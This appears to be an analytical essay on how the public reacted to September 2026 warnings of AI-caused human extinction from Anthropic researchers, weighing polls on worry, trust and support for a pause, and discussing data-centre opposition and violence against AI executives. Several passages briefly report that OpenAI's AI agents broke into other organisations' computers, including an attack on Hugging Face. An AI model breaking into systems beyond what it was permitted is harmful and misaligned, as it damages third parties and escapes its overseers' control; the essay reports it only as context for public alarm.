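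Both men also said the danger lay in the future. Coxon told CNN that there was currently no risk of extinction because present models were not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Hubinger wrote that present models posed a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

"More than 10%" is an unusual way to state uncertainty, because it gives a minimum without a maximum. Someone could write it whether they thought the chance was 11% or 90%. In the sea-level experiment by Howe and colleagues, people trusted scientists more when they gave both ends of a range, and no experiment seems to have tested a minimum on its own. The figure is also easy to get wrong. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported that Hubinger had put the chance *under* 10%, when he had written "more than 10%".

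The posts didn't tell ordinary people what they could do. Coxon urged researchers at the AI companies to call for different conditions, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. A member of the public could at most ask a politician to support such a ban.

### Why these warnings spread

The Wall Street Journal described the reaction in an article carried by the Hindustan Times. Posts by Coxon and a colleague drew hundreds of millions of views. Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI had more than ten times its usual traffic, a record for the page. Nate Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, sold more books that Wednesday than he usually sells in a week. He had made much the same argument for years and said it "never broke containment until now".

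Four features could explain the difference: the warnings came from insiders, gave a probability, gave dates, and followed real incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Other recent warnings also came from insiders. In July, well over 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for regulation and a slower pace. Scripps News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned two days before Coxon's resignation that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it. Pachocki's warning also came well after the July attack on Hugging Face, so neither insider knowledge nor a recent incident seems to have been enough.

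Coxon and Hubinger added a blunt statement about everyone dying, a probability, and a resignation. The resignation may have mattered most for credibility. When company heads warn about their own products, listeners can ask why they keep building them, but Coxon had just resigned. However, he was a relatively junior researcher, and Scripps News attributes much of the attention to Hubinger's reply. Hubinger, a senior colleague, both confirmed the warning and gave a probability, so we can't tell which made more difference. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, as saying that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

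Luck presumably helped, since many alarming posts get little attention and a few early shares by people with large followings can determine which ones spread. Coxon said the outcry surprised him and that nobody could manufacture such a response. Allies of the Trump administration suspected that nonprofits worried about AI had worked with him to amplify his message. Coxon replied that he had consulted others who had left AI companies, but that the decision was his own.

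Earlier warnings may also have prepared the audience. That week, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, got a message from his ex-girlfriend telling him it was exactly what he had been saying for years. She apparently remembered his warnings, though they had seemed to achieve little at the time. If many people reacted as she did, measuring only the immediate response to a warning will underestimate its effect.

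The newspaper's vivid examples of alarm come from reporters who were looking for it. A congressman described parents approaching him at his daughter's hockey game, and a minister described questions at a Bible study. The same article also quotes an executive coach who had spoken to about a dozen heads of technology startups, none of whom took the threat to humanity seriously. The article describes none of the flight or selfish disorder that disaster researchers mean by "panic", the word it uses for the reaction. People mainly asked questions, read, and sent each other links, as Lindell and Perry would expect when a warning leaves people unsure what to do.

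### Before and after

A poll represents the public better than a collection of anecdotes if its sample is representative. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and excluded any that used opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

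The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which add up to the 73% reported in headlines. The poll doesn't show how many people were concerned in August. In both March and September, Quinnipiac asked a different question, whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The table shows the results and two figures from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

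| Answer | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 34%, March 2026 | 34%, September 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 |

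The Quinnipiac figures hardly changed, and if September's sample was about as large as March's 1,397 people, chance could easily produce a two-point difference. This is evidence against a general decline in opinion of AI, but weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because someone can find a chatbot useful and still worry about what later systems might do. The March figure was also high, and people who already expected more harm than good could not show greater alarm on a question with only two main answers.

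YouGov asked directly about the end of humanity, but its polls were three years apart. Liberals became much more worried over that time, while conservatives did not. The rise could have come from Coxon's post, three years of new AI products, or liberals' dislike of a president who has promoted AI.

Pew's surveys show that Americans' opinion of AI was worsening well before September. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Pew published the June results on 16 September, eight days after Coxon resigned, so readers could easily mistake them for a reaction to him.

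In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, suggests a similar trend in the United States. Neither headline shows whether the warnings caused a jump in worry or whether worry was already rising.

### A risk that some call almost certain

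The research firm Public First polled 2,064 Americans for Politico on 13–15 September, less than a week after the posts. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, including 20% who called the risk significant and 17% who called destruction almost certain.

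That last group, about one American in six, claimed to be far more certain than Hubinger's "more than 10%" would justify. Some may have remembered the harm but forgotten the probability, as residents near Parkfield forgot the details of the earthquake forecast there. Others may have clicked the most dramatic option without much thought, which is a particular problem in online polls. "Moderate risk" could also mean anything from a 5% to a 40% chance. The poll is therefore good evidence that many people take the idea seriously, but it doesn't reliably measure how likely they think it is.

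Public First put the same questions to people in five other countries. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity and 12.2% thought it almost certain, while Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried. American politics therefore doesn't fully explain the concern, although it does affect it in the United States. President Trump dismissed the extinction risk as a hoax on 14 September, the second day of the poll, yet 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters.

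Other surveys found larger gaps between the parties. In the YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. These gaps can't show that the parties moved further apart in September, because the surveys asked different questions and Pew had already found Democrats more worried than Republicans in June. Trump's dismissal may have kept some of his supporters from becoming more worried, but the polls don't test that.

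### Stop, pause or slow down

Newspapers reported support for a pause, a slowdown or regulation almost interchangeably, but how many people wanted each depended on the choices they were given.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First, US | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, US | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
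| Opinium, UK | Options including a pause until there are stronger safeguards and stopping altogether | 37% pause, 18% stop |
| AP-NORC, US | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

Quinnipiac gave respondents the option of a slowdown, and nearly half chose it. The Politico poll described only a pause or continued development, so some people who preferred a slowdown may have chosen the pause. Telling people that AI is already "good enough" also gives them a reason to support a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came closer to Quinnipiac's result, reporting that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

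Despite these differences in wording, supporters of restraint clearly outnumber opponents. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Support reflected more than fear of extinction. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone who worries mainly about criminals or job losses has good reason to support the same rules as someone who worries about superintelligence.

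### Sincere warnings from people nobody trusts

About half of the Americans in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The French answers were almost the same, at 49.2% and 25.4%, although the share who saw marketing rose to 34.2% among those aged 25 to 34. The Express Tribune describes those giving the warnings as industry leaders, while Clubic describes them as employees of AI companies. The difference matters because an employee who resigns gives up more than a chief executive who gives an interview.

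Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by the September posts but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. The French AI company Mistral accused the two firms of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. The first charge is that the warnings exaggerate how powerful the product is, and the second is that they are a way to keep rivals out. A company could do either even if its researchers were sincerely afraid.

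People can think the warnings are sincere and still distrust the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29% had little and 45% had none at all). In Politico's poll, 50% thought the warnings were sincere. If the two polls describe the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans must hold both views, because 50% and 74% add up to 124%.

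A chief executive who says that his product might kill everyone, and keeps building it, may be honest about the danger and still seem reckless. Research on "stealing thunder" suggests that people give organisations some credit for disclosing their own bad news, but the organisations studied were usually disclosing a fault they meant to fix. We don't know whether the warnings lowered trust in AI leaders or whether trust was already that low.

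Many Americans also distrusted politicians on AI. In a poll of 2,140 Americans on 24–28 September, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, so many of them must also have been people who trusted neither party.

### What people did

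In Britain, the polling firm Opinium asked people whether the warnings had changed their behaviour. Almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. About a third of those aged 18 to 34 said the same. The great majority of these people had cut down rather than stopped.

This would be a much larger change in behaviour than most warnings achieve, but there are reasons to doubt it. People who have just heard a lot of frightening news may want to look consistent, and few keep count of how often they use a chatbot. Respondents also had to identify the cause of their own behaviour, which people do badly. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they would sign a petition than seemed willing to when they got the link. A drop in the companies' usage figures for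 Britain would be much better evidence.

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI every week and that their concerns did not appear to be stopping regular use. The two polls could both be right, since someone who has cut down from daily to weekly use is still a weekly user, but there is no sign of a mass boycott.

Cutting down on AI use is also an odd response to a warning about superintelligence, because one person's questions to a chatbot have almost no effect on whether companies build a dangerous system. It might make more sense for someone worried about privacy. People may have chosen it because it was one of the few things they could do alone. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects to compete with self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*,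 Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Some people acted on the warnings. Palisade Research, which normally depends on grants, received several individual donations in two days, including one of $40,000. On 21 September, activists from the campaign group PauseAI took the warnings to the European Parliament in Brussels. Staff at Ketryx, which makes compliance software for medical-device manufacturers, decided to review all their risk-management systems after customers raised worries about AI. A manager at the security firm Quest Software said customers were now preparing to be hacked, which he attributed to both the posts and the Hugging Face attack.

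### Whether the alarm lasted

Worry about AI was still high in October. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 Americans on 9–13 October, 17% thought AI was extremely bad for society and 2% thought it extremely good. An AP-NORC poll two weeks earlier found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. But the two polls asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether worry rose or fell.

To find out whether worry faded, a pollster would need to have asked the same question in August, mid-September and December. The survey experiments give some reason to expect that it would fade. Battiston and colleagues found effects on policy views that were gone within a couple of months. But their participants had read only one statement, while the public in 2026 kept hearing about AI every day. A long series of warnings and incidents could keep worry high even if the effect of each one wears off.

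### Anger, unrest and data centres

Few of these polls measured anger. Someone who tells Quinnipiac that they have no trust in AI leaders may be furious with them or merely cynical. The theory of anger discussed earlier would predict more hostility towards AI companies than towards geologists, because the companies create the danger they warn about. But poll figures on worry, distrust and support for regulation don't show whether that hostility exists.

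In the King's College London survey, one in five people thought that AI would lead to civil unrest. This is a forecast of other people's behaviour, so it doesn't show how many would take part. People who would never riot can still expect riots if unemployment rises, and someone planning to riot may not tell a pollster. The survey was largely about jobs, so the answer probably reflects fear of economic upheaval more than a reaction to warnings of extinction. The result does show that many people find unrest plausible, which could matter if politicians start to plan for it.

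Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, has been more visible. The Associated Press reports that data centres have become a prominent issue in major races before the American midterm elections. Opponents mostly object to local effects, such as higher electricity bills, water use and noise. They know whom to blame, and they can influence the decision to build because a council can refuse a permit. Residents can object for these reasons without having heard of Coxon.

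Warnings about AI may help campaigns against data centres. A neighbour who is unsure about a data centre may oppose it more readily after hearing that the technology inside could be dangerous, and campaigners against AI can find allies who care mainly about their bills. But not every protest against a data centre is a reaction to warnings about AI. The same is true of the opposition to AI-enabled surveillance cameras that grew in the United States over the summer, where people were objecting to a technology already in use on their streets.

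### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The attack led to a dispute about whether people who warn of extinction are partly responsible for violence against AI companies. The attack happened five months before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings can't have caused it, but Soares and others had been giving similar warnings for years.

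Critics of apocalyptic language argue that it can make violence look like self-defence. Someone who takes literally the claim that a company is about to kill everyone might conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. Most listeners will never reason that way, but when a warning reaches 50 million people, one who does could be enough to cause violence, and the speaker cannot know who is listening. These critics therefore say that even forecasters who think the risk is high should avoid describing AI developers as people about to commit murder.

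A person can warn of a catastrophe and condemn violence without contradiction. Even if the danger is real, attacking one executive would not help, because his company and its competitors would carry on and the public would have a reason to dismiss the people giving the warning. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it would also deprive voters and legislators of the chance to reduce it lawfully. Coxon's announcement fits this position, because he used alarming language but also wrote that he was optimistic about coordination and called for agreements between companies.

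Both arguments have some merit, and they conflict less than they seem to. The reply shows that people can give warnings and still oppose violence, but it doesn't show that warnings never contribute to violence. The critics identify a plausible risk, but they would need to show that it outweighs the benefit of warning people. Much also depends on wording, since a forecaster can say "I think there is a 10% chance that this kills everyone, and we need a law to prevent it" without calling anybody a murderer.

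Others blame talk of inevitability. Technology executives often say that AI will transform every job whether people like it or not, and that if one company stops, another will build it. People who believe this may decide that voting, striking and protesting are pointless. Coxon criticised the same attitude inside the companies when he asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". However, people who feel powerless usually withdraw, which fits the experiments by Granulo and colleagues. But we can't infer much from an average about the rare person who turns to violence, so the explanation could still be right about him.

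A single attack on an AI executive can't show that warnings made such violence more likely. Attackers also target executives in industries that nobody accuses of endangering humanity. In December 2024, for example, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of a health insurer, in New York. Even an attacker who quotes a warning might have found another justification without it.

Little can be learned from a single case about whether warnings make such attacks more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that without any warnings they would happen once every two years on average. The chance of at least one in a given year would then be about 39%. If warnings doubled the rate, the chance would be about 63%. An attack would be unsurprising either way, so researchers would need many more attacks to tell whether warnings had raised the rate.

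### What arrived with the warnings

The September posts came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. People were also worried about their jobs, electricity prices had become a political issue, and the midterm elections were approaching. Any of these could have raised worry about AI without Coxon's warning, but the events and the warning could also have reinforced each other. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, and his claim that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything probably sounded more believable to people who had read about the attack. If so, it makes little sense to divide the alarm between the warning and the attack, because neither might have had much effect alone.

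A survey already in progress on 8 September would separate the effects of that week's events from those of the rest of the year better than any of the published polls. Researchers could compare people interviewed on the 7th with people interviewed on the 10th. Electricity prices and fears about jobs would have been almost the same on both days, and everyone would have had equal time to hear about Hugging Face. Smith's survey of Scottish meat consumers, which happened to precede the BSE announcement, had a similar advantage. The comparison would still combine the effects of Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's number and the celebrities who repeated them.

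Even a perfect measurement of the public's reaction that week might not apply to other warnings. Coxon and Hubinger were warning about work they had done themselves, one at a company he had just left and the other at his current employer. This gave them unusual knowledge, and about a quarter of the public thought it also gave them a commercial motive. A university scientist who gave the same probability and date would have neither, and the public might react more calmly or ignore the warning.
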